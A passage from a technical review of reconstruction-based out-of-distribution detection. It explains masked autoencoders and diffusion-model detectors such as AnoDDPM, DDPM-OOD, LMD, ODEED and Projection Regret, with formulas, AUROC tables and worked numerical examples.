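Most of this evidence concerns local anomalies, such as a scratch on a tile, a tumour in a brain scan, a person running past a camera, or a few seconds of unusual sound. The rest of the input is normal, so the network can use it to predict what the masked part should contain. None of these studies measures how well reconstruction error detects whole images from a different source, so their AUROCs are not comparable with those of the plain autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

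If an anomaly fills the whole image, masking cannot hide all of it. The visible patches are anomalous too, and they may be enough to predict the masked ones. Chen and colleagues describe a similar failure in time series, where a masked autoencoder can reconstruct an anomaly well if it fills the entire window, because nothing in the window indicates that it is abnormal. This was one of their reasons for adding a model of the training data as a whole.

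How well reconstruction error detects OOD inputs may depend largely on what the reconstructor has learned. A network trained only on chest X-rays may be unable to predict the hidden patches in a photograph of a truck, so the error would be high. A network trained on ImageNet has learned patterns from a wide range of scenes, and in its zero-shot form MAEDAY has no information about which of them are normal for the task. It measures whether the parts of an image are consistent with one another. On a carpet production line, a flawless sheet of leather should therefore receive a low anomaly score, although it is plainly OOD.

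Even a reconstructor trained only on ID data could fail to detect simple OOD images, as the plain autoencoder did with house numbers. Masking prevents the model from copying hidden pixels, but a few visible patches may be enough for it to predict large areas of even colour, whatever its training data.

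## Diffusion models: adding noise and removing it

A diffusion detector adds random noise to every pixel, whereas masking leaves some patches of the image intact. The operator can set the noise anywhere from barely visible to strong enough to hide the image completely. The detectors below build on the model from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which was designed to generate new images by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it. A detector starts partway through this process, with a noisy copy of the input.

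### Adding the noise

Call the original image x₀, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Its noisy version at noise level t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

Here ε is an image of pure noise, in which every value comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise level t is a whole number from 1 to T, and Ho and colleagues set T = 1,000. The number ᾱ_t lies between 0 and 1 and determines the proportions of image and noise.

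The value of ᾱ_t comes from a schedule of small steps. Step s multiplies the current image by √(1 − β_s) and adds noise of variance β_s, where β_s rises evenly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. ᾱ_t is the product α₁α₂…α_t, where α_s = 1 − β_s. The formula gives the image at noise level t directly, so neither training nor detection has to add the noise step by step. With this schedule, the two weights are as follows.

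| Noise level t | Weight of the image, √ᾱ_t | Weight of the noise, √(1 − ᾱ_t) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.170 |
| 250 | 0.724 | 0.690 |
| 500 | 0.280 | 0.960 |
| 750 | 0.058 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |

Large areas of light and dark remain visible at higher noise levels than these weights suggest, because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and partly cancels when averaged over an area. At level 500, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.96 in a single pixel but 0.096 in the average of a 10×10 block, well below the image's weight of 0.28. Fine detail covers too few pixels to benefit much from this averaging, so it disappears at much lower noise levels.

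### Removing it

To train the network, the developer repeats four steps:

1. Pick a training image x₀, a random noise level t and a random noise image ε.
2. Mix them into x_t with the formula above.
3. Give the network x_t and t, and let it predict the noise. Its prediction is ε_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for the network's weights.
4. Adjust θ to reduce the squared error of the prediction.

The training loss is the average of that error over images, noise levels and noise:

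L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

Because t is an input, a single network learns to handle every noise level. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages, enlarges it again, and passes detail directly from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging stage.

A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean image, since the mixing formula can be solved for x₀:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t.

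This one-step estimate is good at low noise levels but magnifies errors at high ones. An error in the predicted noise becomes an error in the image that is 0.95 times as large at level 250, 3.4 times as large at level 500 and 17 times as large at level 750. Training on squared error also pushes the network towards the average of all the images that could have produced x_t, and that average is blurry when little of the input remains.

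The usual procedure therefore removes the noise gradually. One step from level t to level t − 1 is

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t z.

The bracket subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, and the factor in front reverses the shrinking from the forward step. The last term adds a little fresh noise z, with a fixed strength σ_t, so that the result has the right amount of noise for level t − 1. The final step omits z. Each step needs one network evaluation, so a restoration from level 250 takes 250 evaluations. Because the noise is random, two restorations of the same input will differ, and the difference grows with the starting level.

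### The noise level as a bottleneck

Graham and colleagues showed how the starting noise level limits what the network can copy. They trained a diffusion model on SVHN house numbers and restored several images from ten noise levels. House numbers still resembled their originals when restoration started from levels as high as 500 or 600. Photographs from CIFAR-10, faces, and flipped house numbers began to differ from their originals above level 100 and bore almost no resemblance to them by level 400. Above about 700, the model returned what looked like new house numbers, whatever the input.

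Most of the useful signal in this example therefore came from the middle noise levels. *Exploring Out-of-distribution Detection for Sparse-view Computed Tomography with Diffusion Models* (Demircan-Tureyen, Lucka and van Leeuwen, 2024) describes this as a trade-off between realism and faithfulness. More noise gives an output closer to the training data but further from the input.

### AnoDDPM: one noise level

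*AnoDDPM* (Wyatt, Leach and colleagues, 2022) used a single noise level to find brain tumours. Its diffusion model was trained on slices from 100 MRI scans of healthy people. For a new slice, the detector adds noise up to level 250, removes it in 250 steps, and squares the difference from the original at every pixel. It marks a pixel as tumour if the squared difference exceeds 0.5. Ideally, the noise hides the tumour and the network replaces it with healthy tissue. Starting the removal at level 250 takes a quarter of the computation of starting from pure noise.

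This worked badly with ordinary Gaussian noise. On 22 scans with tumours, the pixel-level AUROC was 0.601, compared with 0.789 for f-AnoGAN, an older detector based on a different kind of generative model. Wyatt and colleagues attribute this to broad shapes surviving the noise. A large tumour is still visible at noise level 250, so the network restores it along with everything else. More noise would hide the tumour, but at level 750 the model returned an image of a completely different brain.

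To solve this, they switched to simplex noise, which is used in computer graphics to produce natural-looking textures. It contains broad patches as well as fine grain, so it can cover a large tumour without erasing the whole image. The change raised the AUROC to 0.863. The Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with the tumour's true outline and is 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.009 to 0.383. *Patch2Loc* (2025) points out that the mathematics of diffusion models assumes Gaussian noise and may not apply to simplex noise. However, a detector only needs the network to remove noise of many strengths, and the network still learns to do that.

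Even gradual noise removal may be unnecessary. *A Survey of Emerging Applications of Diffusion Probabilistic Models in MRI* (2023) describes a comparison on head scans in which a simple denoising autoencoder with well-chosen noise detected anomalies better than diffusion models, although the diffusion models produced more convincing images of healthy tissue.

Choosing the noise level is the harder problem. Wyatt and colleagues chose 250 by grid search, apparently on the same tumour scans they used for evaluation. When they tried every level from 1 to 1,000 on two large tumours, the best level differed greatly between them, so it depends on more than the size of the anomaly. In *Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (2024), the best setting was simplex noise at level 50, with an AUROC of 70.8 out of 100. In that study, Gaussian noise gave more accurate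 restorations of healthy scans but worse detection. *RDDPM* (2025) still adds noise for a quarter of the training steps, or 250 in its example.

Graham and colleagues had the same difficulty with whole images. They adapted AnoDDPM to OOD detection but went back to Gaussian noise because simplex noise made the results worse. Raising the noise level from 250 to 500 increased the AUROC from 37.8 to 51.0 with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, but reduced it from 90.4 to 74.8 with the datasets swapped. The best noise level, like the best width for an autoencoder's code, depends on the OOD inputs, which the developer usually does not have.

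### DDPM-OOD: a hundred noise levels

Graham and colleagues' own detector, DDPM-OOD, avoids the choice by using the whole range. After training a diffusion model on ID data, it scores an input x as follows:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of x, at levels 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000.
2. Restore each copy. A faster sampling method covers ten levels with each network evaluation, so the copy at level 1,000 takes 100 evaluations and the copy at level 10 takes one. The whole set takes about 5,050.
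3. Compare each restored image with x in two ways, by mean squared error and by LPIPS, a distance between the features that a trained vision network computes from the two images. This gives 200 errors.
4. Convert each error into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for familiar images.
5. Average the 200 z-scores.

In symbols, let d_{m,t} be the error of the input under measure m at level t, and let μ_{m,t} and s_{m,t} be the mean and standard deviation of the same error over the calibration set. With N = 100 levels, the score is

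S(x) = (1/2N) Σ_m Σ_t (d_{m,t} − μ_{m,t}) / s_{m,t}.

The conversion matters because errors grow with the noise level. In an example with invented numbers, a detector uses three noise levels and measures only squared error. It scores two inputs, an OOD input and an ID image that the diffusion model happens to restore badly from the highest level.

| Noise level | Calibration mean | Calibration standard deviation | OOD error | OOD z-score | ID error | ID z-score |
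|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 3.0 | 0.010 | 0.0 |
| 400 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.065 | 2.5 | 0.040 | 0.0 |
| 900 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.270 | 1.4 |
| Average | | | 0.102 | 2.0 | 0.107 | 0.47 |

The plain average of the errors is slightly higher for the ID image than for the OOD image, because level 900 dominates the sum. The error at that level carries little information about either input, since the model is mostly generating new images there. Z-scores put the levels on a comparable scale, and the OOD image then scores about four times as high as the ID image.

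The z-scores are averaged with their signs. If the model restores an input more accurately than it restores typical ID images, the z-score is negative and lowers the average. An unusually low error therefore counts as evidence that the input is ID, so the detector can miss an OOD input that is easy to restore.

Graham and colleagues also tried combining the 200 errors with a mixture of Gaussian distributions and with a one-class support vector machine, which are more flexible than a simple average. Both methods learn the shape of the ID errors from held-out data. Neither beat the average on any pair of datasets. With CIFAR-10 as ID and faces as OOD, for example, they scored 55.8 and 56.8, and the average scored 68.5. Graham and colleagues suspect that the flexible methods overfitted where the errors were noisy and the ID and OOD groups overlapped.

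### What the hundred levels achieved

The main test used four ID datasets of small images: FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The OOD images came from the other datasets or from the ID dataset itself, flipped vertically or horizontally, which gave 15 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. Graham and colleagues ranked nine detectors by AUROC on each pair. DDPM-OOD had the best average rank, 1.9, followed by Density-of-States Estimation, the repaired likelihood method, at 3.5.

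The table shows eight of the 15 pairs, with AUROC out of 100. "One level" is the adapted AnoDDPM at level 250, which uses squared error. The next two columns are versions of DDPM-OOD that each use a single measure. The last row averages each detector's results over all 15.

| ID, OOD | Density of states | One level | 100 levels, squared error | 100 levels, LPIPS | DDPM-OOD (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
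| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 96.4 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 98.5 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 54.6 | 60.2 | 70.3 | 50.5 | 68.5 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 80.2 | 86.3 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 99.9 | 94.2 | 99.7 | 87.5 | 99.6 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 98.1 | 91.8 | 92.4 | 95.4 | 97.4 |
| CelebA, top to bottom | 69.6 | 78.1 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-10, top to bottom | 51.0 | 54.2 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 63.2 |
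| CIFAR-10, left to right | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Average of 15 pairs | 71.8 | 66.8 | 71.7 | 74.8 | 79.5 |

DDPM-OOD scored 97.9 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair on which the plain autoencoder scored 3.2. It beat Density-of-States Estimation on 13 of the 15 pairs, although several wins were by less than half a point, and a ranking gives these the same weight as larger wins. The largest gains were on flipped images, such as upside-down faces.

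Other flipped images remained close to chance. House numbers scored an AUROC of 58.2 when flipped top to bottom and 61.6 left to right, and photographs and faces flipped left to right scored 50.5 and 50.3. The last two scores are hardly failures, since a mirrored photograph of a dog is about as plausible as the original and there may be nothing to detect. The 63.2 for CIFAR-10 images flipped top to bottom is a weakness, because an upside-down truck is less plausible than an upright one. On CIFAR-10 against faces, DDPM-OOD reached only 68.5, below the plain autoencoder's 75.3.

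Using many noise levels means the developer doesn't have to choose one, but a narrower range sometimes works better. When Graham and colleagues restricted the starting levels to 200 and below, the AUROC for house numbers flipped top to bottom rose from 58.2 to 62.7. However, the AUROC for clothing against handwritten digits fell from 97.4 to 69.7, and none of the ranges they tried did better than the full one on average.

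They also tested the detector on MedNIST, which has 10,000 images of each of six kinds: X-rays of hands and chests, CT scans of the abdomen, chest and head, and MRI scans of the breast. They trained on one kind at a time and treated the other five as OOD. At 64×64 pixels, the AUROC was at least 99.3 for every kind, and at 128×128 it was at least 99.5. Density-of-States Estimation did about as well on most kinds, but its AUROC was only 76.5 at 64×64 when trained on chest X-rays.

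A hand X-ray and a head scan look nothing alike, so these near-perfect results are weak evidence of how well the detectors handle near-OOD inputs, such as a child's chest X-ray. The larger images were also enlarged copies of the smaller ones, with no extra detail. The results still show that the right noise level depends on image size. At level 250, the one-level detector scored 88.4 for breast scans at 64×64 and 98.9 at 128×128. Doubling the width and height spreads each feature over four times as many pixels, so more of the noise cancels and the feature survives to a higher noise level. A detector that covers the whole range of noise levels needs no adjustment for image size.

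These results date from 2022, and Graham and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves. In *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) warn that such comparisons can change with the diffusion model, noise levels and computing budget.

### What LPIPS contributes

DDPM-OOD's success on CIFAR-10 against SVHN came mostly from LPIPS and had little to do with its hundred noise levels. With LPIPS alone, the AUROC was 98.5. With squared error alone, all hundred levels gave 40.2, which is below chance and barely more than the 37.8 from a single level. The diffusion model restored house numbers with slightly smaller pixel errors than the photographs it had trained on, the same reversal that made the plain autoencoder fail.

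Over all 15 pairs, using a hundred noise levels instead of one raised the average from 66.8 to 71.7, and adding LPIPS raised it to 79.5. Without LPIPS, DDPM-OOD would have matched Density-of-States Estimation on average.

LPIPS is also unreliable on its own. On CIFAR-10 against faces it scored 50.5, no better than guessing, while squared error scored 70.3. On house numbers against faces, LPIPS scored 87.5 and squared error scored 99.7. Squared error depends on how far each pixel value has moved, so it stays small when a smooth image comes back nearly as smooth, whereas LPIPS responds to changes in edges and textures even where the pixel values differ little. Combining the two measures came close to the better score on these pairs and beat both on most of the others.

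This improvement depends on another pretrained network. Graham and colleagues computed LPIPS with AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on labelled everyday photographs. DDPM-OOD needs no labels for its own ID data, but part of its lead may come from AlexNet's features and not from diffusion, since neither the plain autoencoder nor the likelihood methods in the comparison used them. Those features may also suit some data badly. Combined with squared error, they separated the MedNIST images well, but spectrograms and sensor readings are much less like photographs, and a developer would have to test whether LPIPS is useful for them.

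### When the input is already damaged

Demircan-Tureyen and colleagues applied DDPM-OOD to a problem in computed tomography (CT) where the OOD detector never receives a clean image. CT calculates an image of an object's interior from X-ray measurements at many angles. Using fewer angles reduces the radiation dose but leaves many images consistent with the measurements. A diffusion model trained on complete images can supply the missing detail, but it may add false features if the object is unlike those in its training data. Demircan-Tureyen and colleagues asked whether the same model could also detect such objects.

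The experiments simulated the problem with handwritten digits. Each model was trained on complete images of one digit (4, 7 or 8), and three similar-looking digits served as OOD inputs. The test images came from measurements at only 4 to 18 angles. The detector turns the measurements into a rough image by filtered backprojection, a standard calculation that leaves streaks when angles are few. It then adds noise to the rough image and restores it. Since the true image is unknown, the detector simulates the measurements that the restored image would give and compares them with the real ones.

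The streaks changed which noise levels were useful. In the experiment with 4s as ID and 7s as OOD, low starting levels left the streaks in place, and a 4 measured at five angles had a larger error than a completely measured 7. The 7s had larger errors only from about level 400, and even then the two groups overlapped heavily.

Demircan-Tureyen and colleagues therefore tried conditioning, which pulls the image towards the real measurements during restoration. The crossover moved down to about level 200, with a clear gap above it. They also dropped the lowest starting levels, 10 and 80, and used 12 levels from 150 to 920. They appear to have based this choice on detection results for the test digits, so they still needed the kind of tuning that using the full range was supposed to make unnecessary.

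Conditioning brought a new weakness. The table gives the AUROC for measurements at 9 to 18 angles.

| ID, OOD | No conditioning | Conditioning | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 | 84.0 | 97.0 | 96.3 |
| 4, 7 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 91.5 |
| 7, 1 | 35.6 | 39.3 | 78.3 |
| 8, 3 | 58.6 | 99.0 | 87.8 |

With 18 angles, the measurements of a 7 contain enough information for a model trained on 4s to restore it almost as well as a 4. Adding noise to the image cannot prevent this, because the model gets the information directly from the measurements. Using only 4 to 6 angles provided less information and made detection easier, raising the AUROC for this pair from 73.4 to 89.6.

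The "weighted" column shows a partial remedy. It mixes the error with conditioning, e_c, and the error without it, e_u:

e = (1 − w) e_c + w e_u, where w = ‖y − Aμ‖² / (‖y‖² + ‖Aμ‖²).

Here y is the real measurements, μ the average training image, and Aμ the measurements it would give. If the input's measurements are far from the average, w is large and the score relies more on the restoration that ignores the measurements. This weighting raised the AUROC for 7s against 1s from 39.3 to 78.3. For 8s against 3s, which conditioning already separated almost perfectly, it lowered the AUROC from 99.0 to 87.8, probably because oddly written 8s are also far from the average and lose the benefit of conditioning.

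## Other corruptions, other comparisons, and reconstruction of features

A designer can change the corruption C, the restoration R and the distance d in the score s(x) = d(x, R(C(x))). The input x can also be a network's features instead of pixels. Each detector below changes one or two of these parts, and their results help show which part matters most.

### Repainting hidden regions with a diffusion model

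Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, combined the corruption of a masked autoencoder with the restoration of a diffusion model. Their detector, called Lift, Map, Detect (LMD), hides half of the image and lets a diffusion model trained on ID data paint the missing half. The model needs no training on masked images, because the visible pixels can guide ordinary noise removal. The restoration starts from pure noise at level T. Each step from level t to level t − 1 then has three parts:

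1. Add noise to the original image up to level t − 1.
2. Remove one step of noise from the working image, which brings it to level t − 1 too.
3. Build the next working image from the visible regions of the first and the hidden regions of the second.

If m is 1 at visible pixels and 0 at hidden ones, the third part is

x_{t−1} = m · x_{t−1}^{original} + (1 − m) · x_{t−1}^{restored}.

Because both pieces have the same amount of noise, the network can treat the mixture as a single image, and the visible content influences the hidden regions at every step.

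The mask is an 8×8 checkerboard, so each square covers 4×4 pixels of a 32×32 image. LMD restores each image ten times and swaps the visible and hidden squares after every attempt, so any two consecutive attempts hide every pixel once. The score is the median LPIPS distance between the ten results and the original. In preliminary tests, the median worked better than the mean.

In a checkerboard mask, every hidden square away from the border has four visible neighbours. Masked autoencoders use high mask ratios to avoid giving the model this much context, but LMD needs it. With too little context, the model may fill the gap with something typical of its training data that still differs from the original, which gives an ID image a high OOD score. When Liu and colleagues trained on handwritten digits and used handwritten Japanese characters as OOD inputs, the checkerboard reached an AUROC of 98.4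 out of 100, while a single masked square over the centre scored below chance. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the shape of the mask made little difference.

Over 12 pairs of datasets, LMD had an average AUROC of 90.7. The best of the seven other methods, a likelihood score corrected for how well the image compresses, averaged 83.3. LMD came first on only five pairs, but it avoided the worst failures. With Japanese characters as ID and digits as OOD, for example, LMD scored 97.8 and a plain autoencoder scored 10.2. LMD did less well with SVHN house numbers as ID. With CIFAR-10 photographs as OOD, it scored 91.4, below the plain autoencoder's 98.1. In *Projection Regret*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) examined the house numbers with the highest LMD scores and found that the mask sometimes removed the content that mattered, so the model produced a different image.

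Liu and colleagues also replaced parts of LMD one at a time, which lets us compare how much each part contributes. The table gives AUROC out of 100, with CIFAR-10 as ID. CIFAR-100, one of the two OOD sets, is near-OOD because it contains similar small photographs of other kinds of object.

| Version | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| LMD | 60.7 | 99.2 |
| Noise up to level 500 instead of masks | 60.0 | 97.6 |
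| Squared error instead of LPIPS | 54.8 | 15.5 |
| Structural similarity instead of LPIPS | 62.4 | 32.9 |
| Features of another pretrained network instead of LPIPS | 71.3 | 97.0 |

Replacing the masks with noise lowered the score by at most 1.6 points on these pairs. Replacing LPIPS with squared error lowered it by 84 points on SVHN and brought back the reversal that made the plain autoencoder fail. Graham and colleagues found the same pattern with their hundred noise levels, so the corruption seems to matter much less than the distance. The last row also supports this, since SimCLRv2, a network trained without labels to recognise altered copies of the same image, improved the result on the near-OOD pair more than any change of mask did.

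LMD takes 10,000 network evaluations, about twice as many as DDPM-OOD, because it makes ten restoration attempts of 1,000 steps each, with one evaluation per step. The version that adds noise up to level 500 instead of masking would need half as many, but it scored 94.1 on clothing against digits, compared with 99.2 for masking. Liu and colleagues concede that LMD is too slow for real-time use. A single attempt may be enough when the two sources differ greatly. With a model trained on faces at 256×256 pixels, one attempt separated faces from everyday photographs with an AUROC of 99.1, although that test used only 100 images from each source.

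### Restoring in one step, or without randomness

Most of this cost comes from removing the noise gradually. Le Bellier and Audebert (2024), in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, used the one-step estimate of the clean image instead, to score satellite images. Their diffusion model adds noise without shrinking the image, so the noise level t is simply the standard deviation of the noise. If D(x, t) is the network's estimate of the clean image, the one-step score is

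s(x) = E_ε d(x, D(x + tε, t)),

averaged over several draws of the noise ε. Each draw takes one evaluation, and the method works only with fairly weak noise, where the estimate is still sharp.

The score also depends on which noise the detector happens to draw. Le Bellier and Audebert removed this source of error with a second method, ODEED, short for ODE encoding and decoding. It relies on the probability-flow equation, an ordinary differential equation that connects each clean image to one particular noisy image. For their type of diffusion model, it takes the form

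dx/dt = (x − D(x, t)) / t.

The right-hand side points from the network's clean estimate towards the current image. As t rises, the equation pushes the image away from the estimate and makes it noisier. As t falls, it pulls the image back. ODEED scores an input as follows:

1. Start with the clean image at a level close to zero and solve the equation up to level t₀.
2. Start from the result and solve the equation back down.
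3. Measure the distance between the final image and the original.

This reconstruction is unusual because it discards no information. An exact solution would return any input unchanged, whether familiar or not, so the error comes from the numerical solver, which moves in finite steps. With the simplest solver and a single step of size h, the forward step adds hv₀ and the backward step subtracts hv₁, where v₀ and v₁ are the directions at the start and end of the step. The returned image is then off by h(v₀ − v₁). This error is large where the direction changes quickly along the path, so ODEED can work only if the network's output is less smooth around unfamiliar images. The equation does not guarantee this, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

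Le Bellier and Audebert used a more accurate solver, Heun's method, which evaluates the network twice per step. They took 5 steps for noise levels below 1 and 20 steps otherwise. Encoding and decoding together therefore require roughly 20 or 80 evaluations, far fewer than LMD requires.

Their main test used SpaceNet 8, a collection of satellite images taken before and after floods in Germany and Louisiana. They trained the models only on images from before the floods. In the first task, every image from after the flood is OOD, including those that show no water. In the second, only images with a flooded building or road are OOD. In the third, the OOD images come from the other region. The table gives AUROC out of 100, first with ID images from Germany, then with ID images from Louisiana.

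| Detector | After the flood | Visible flooding | Other region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with Mahalanobis distance | 48.9, 30.8 | 51.4, 72.5 | 49.6, 52.0 |
| One step, squared error | 28.8, 42.2 | 68.5, 73.4 | 86.3, 33.5 |
| One step, LPIPS | 74.5, 90.9 | 60.5, 76.8 | 79.6, 82.1 |
| ODEED, squared error | 65.6, 69.0 | 83.6, 86.9 | 41.2, 60.9 |
| ODEED, LPIPS | 87.9, 94.5 | 75.3, 64.1 | 54.3, 68.3 |

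ODEED was the best detector on both flood tasks, but with a different distance on each. Le Bellier and Audebert suggest that images from after the flood differ in overall appearance, which LPIPS measures well, whereas visible flooding is a local change that affects LPIPS only slightly. The best noise level also depended on the task and the distance, and they tuned it on a validation set. An operator would therefore need to know roughly what kind of change to expect.

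The results for visible flooding are less certain than the others. Almost all the false positive rates reported for this task are multiples of 1/15 for Germany and 1/35 for Louisiana, which suggests that the test sets contained only about 15 and 35 flooded images. The labels are also imperfect, because a flooded field without buildings or roads counts as dry.

ODEED was poor at recognising the other region. Le Bellier and Audebert suspect that at low noise levels the model can reconstruct landscapes it has never seen. A further experiment supports this. The model trained on Germany separated Louisiana's images from before and after the flood about as well as the model trained on Louisiana did (94.6 and 94.5). This would help someone looking for floods in a new area, but the German model gave higher errors to both groups of images, so the operator would have to reset the threshold.

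Average image brightness, which requires no network, separated cloudy from clear satellite images with an AUROC of 88.3, compared with 85.1 for a diffusion model using one-step denoising and squared error. At a strict threshold, however, brightness wrongly accepted 41.6% of the cloudy images, compared with 29.1% for the diffusion model.

### Subtracting the error of the background

The near-OOD pair of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was hard for LMD with every mask. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the background, because photographs in the two collections have similar skies, lawns and walls, and restoring these produces some error in every image. If the object is small, the background error can hide the difference between a familiar object and an unfamiliar one.

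Their detector, Projection Regret, measures the error of the background separately and subtracts it. It uses an operation they call projection: add noise up to a middle level, then restore. At a suitable level, projection turns an unfamiliar object into a familiar one and leaves the background roughly as it was. Write P_a(x) for the projection of x from noise level a. The score is

S(x) = E[d(x, P_b(x))] − E[d(x′, P_b(x′))], where x′ = P_a(x).

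The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error at level b. The second is the error of reconstructing x′, a projection of the input that should contain only familiar content. Since x′ has nearly the same background as x, the two background errors should roughly cancel.

Suppose a model trained on churches receives two images, one of a bridge against a plain sky and one of a church in front of detailed trees. With invented numbers, the bridge has a reconstruction error of 0.20 and the church, because of the trees, has an error of 0.25. A detector that uses only this error would rank the church as more suspicious. Projection turns the bridge into a church against the same plain sky, and the second error is only 0.08. The church remains a church in front of trees, with a second error of 0.23. The error falls by 0.12 for the bridge and 0.02 for the church, so ranking by the difference correctly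 makes the bridge more suspicious.

A score like this requires many restorations, so Choi and colleagues used a consistency model, which is related to diffusion models and learns to turn an image at any noise level into a clean one in a single evaluation. The table shows the AUROC out of 100 with CIFAR-10 as ID. LMD uses the same consistency model here, and LSUN consists of photographs of scenes.

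| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 97.9 | 62.0 | 73.4 | 68.6 |
| First term only | 96.6 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 71.8 |
| Both terms | 98.6 | 76.0 | 82.8 | 79.5 |
| Both terms, several pairs of levels | 99.3 | 77.5 | 83.7 | 81.4 |

The subtraction improved the score most, by 9.3 points on CIFAR-100, and summing the scores over several pairs of noise levels added a little more. With house numbers as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, where LMD's masks had caused problems, the score rose from 83.2 to 99.5. But with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, Projection Regret scored 57.7 and LMD 57.3. A model trained on a hundred kinds of object may restore a new kind without changing it much, and then the subtraction would not help detect it.

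Choi and colleagues also chose the noise levels without using real OOD inputs. They rotated ID images, treated the rotated copies as OOD, and looked for the pair of noise levels at which detection worked best. They then used several pairs around that one. The resulting settings worked on other datasets, although rotated photographs are only a stand-in for real OOD inputs.

Choi and colleagues tried to avoid the separate network behind LPIPS by computing a distance from the consistency model's internal features. This distance scored 73.4 on CIFAR-100 and 91.7 on SVHN, compared with 77.5 and 99.3 for LPIPS, and did slightly better than LPIPS on LSUN. Structural similarity, which had worked well on X-rays, scored 32.8 on SVHN. A developer whose data look nothing like photographs could therefore use the model's features instead of LPIPS, with somewhat worse detection.

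The full setting uses 40 projected images and ten restorations, so one pair of noise levels takes 450 network evaluations if the detector restores the input and each projected image ten times. With ten projected images and five restorations, the count falls to 65, while the AUROC on CIFAR-100 falls only to 76.1. Using an ordinary diffusion model for those restorations raised the AUROC to 76.3 but took about 16 times as much computation. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that even their fast version is much slower than other reconstruction methods, and that consistency models may produce worse images at high resolution.

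DiffGuard, which Gao and colleagues presented in 2023, brings the deployed classifier into the comparison. It restores the image using the classifier's predicted label and checks for a mismatch with the original. If a classifier trained only on cats and dogs labels a fox as a dog, a diffusion model given the label "dog" should change the fox's muzzle and ears, but it should leave a real dog mostly unchanged. The method needs a diffusion model that accepts labels, so it suits classifiers better than models with other kinds of output.

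### Comparing in the classifier's features

The features behind LPIPS come from a network that has nothing to do with the task. Jiang, Ge and colleagues, in *READ* (2023), used the features of the classifier that the detector protects. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructs the pixels. The classifier then processes both the original x and the reconstruction x̂, and the detector compares the features f(x) and f(x̂) from the layer before the final decision:

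e(x) = (f(x) − f(x̂))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − f(x̂)).

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within each class. The final score adds the distance from f(x) to the nearest class in the training data. Both terms are distances in the same space, so the detector can add them without rescaling either one.

With CIFAR-10 as ID, Jiang and colleagues found the reversal whether they measured the error in pixels or in features. In both cases, simple images such as house numbers had lower errors than the ID images, images of similar complexity had about the same errors, and only more complex images had higher ones.

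To fix this, they halve the error of any image of ordinary complexity, measuring complexity by how far lossless compression shrinks the image. Suppose a photograph of ordinary complexity has an error of 1.0 and a house number has an error of 0.6. The photograph's error falls to 0.5, so the house number, still at 0.6, now ranks as more suspicious. The ordinary range excludes the simplest and the most complex 5% of the training images, so some familiar images don't get the reduction and are more likely to cause false alarms. The adjustment also doesn't help detect near-OOD images of ordinary complexity. It effectively adds a separate complexity test to the reconstruction error, much like the correction that the best competing method in Liu and colleagues' comparison applied to likelihood.

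Jiang and colleagues report that on a CIFAR-10 classifier, READ lowered the average false positive rate at 95% detection by up to 9.8% compared with earlier detectors. READ needs one pass through the autoencoder and a second pass through the classifier. It also shifts each input slightly in the direction that changes the score most, which requires calculating gradients and rescoring the input. Like Choi and colleagues, they tuned their settings on artificial OOD inputs, in this case noise and damaged ID images.

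### Reconstructing the features themselves

A detector can also reconstruct features instead of pixels. Zhou argued that restoring an image exactly requires much detail irrelevant to whether the image is familiar. That detail forces an autoencoder to use a wide code. He therefore reconstructed the classifier's feature vector v, taken from the layer before the final decision, which has far fewer numbers than the image and has already lost most of the irrelevant detail.

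The first attempt went badly. With CIFAR-100 as ID and crops of LSUN scenes as OOD, an existing image autoencoder had an AUROC of 70.0. Reconstructing features instead of pixels lowered it to 7.5. Classifiers tend to respond weakly to unfamiliar images, so the feature vectors of OOD inputs are short, and a short vector tends to have a small reconstruction error. Zhou proved that for a fully connected autoencoder like his, the error of an input x is at most

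‖I − Γ‖ · ‖x‖ + ‖B‖,

where Γ and B are a matrix and a vector that describe the network's behaviour near x, and I is the identity matrix. The upper limit on the error therefore grows with the length of the vector.

The remedy is to divide the error by the length of the original vector:

d(v, ṽ) = ‖v − ṽ‖ / ‖v‖.

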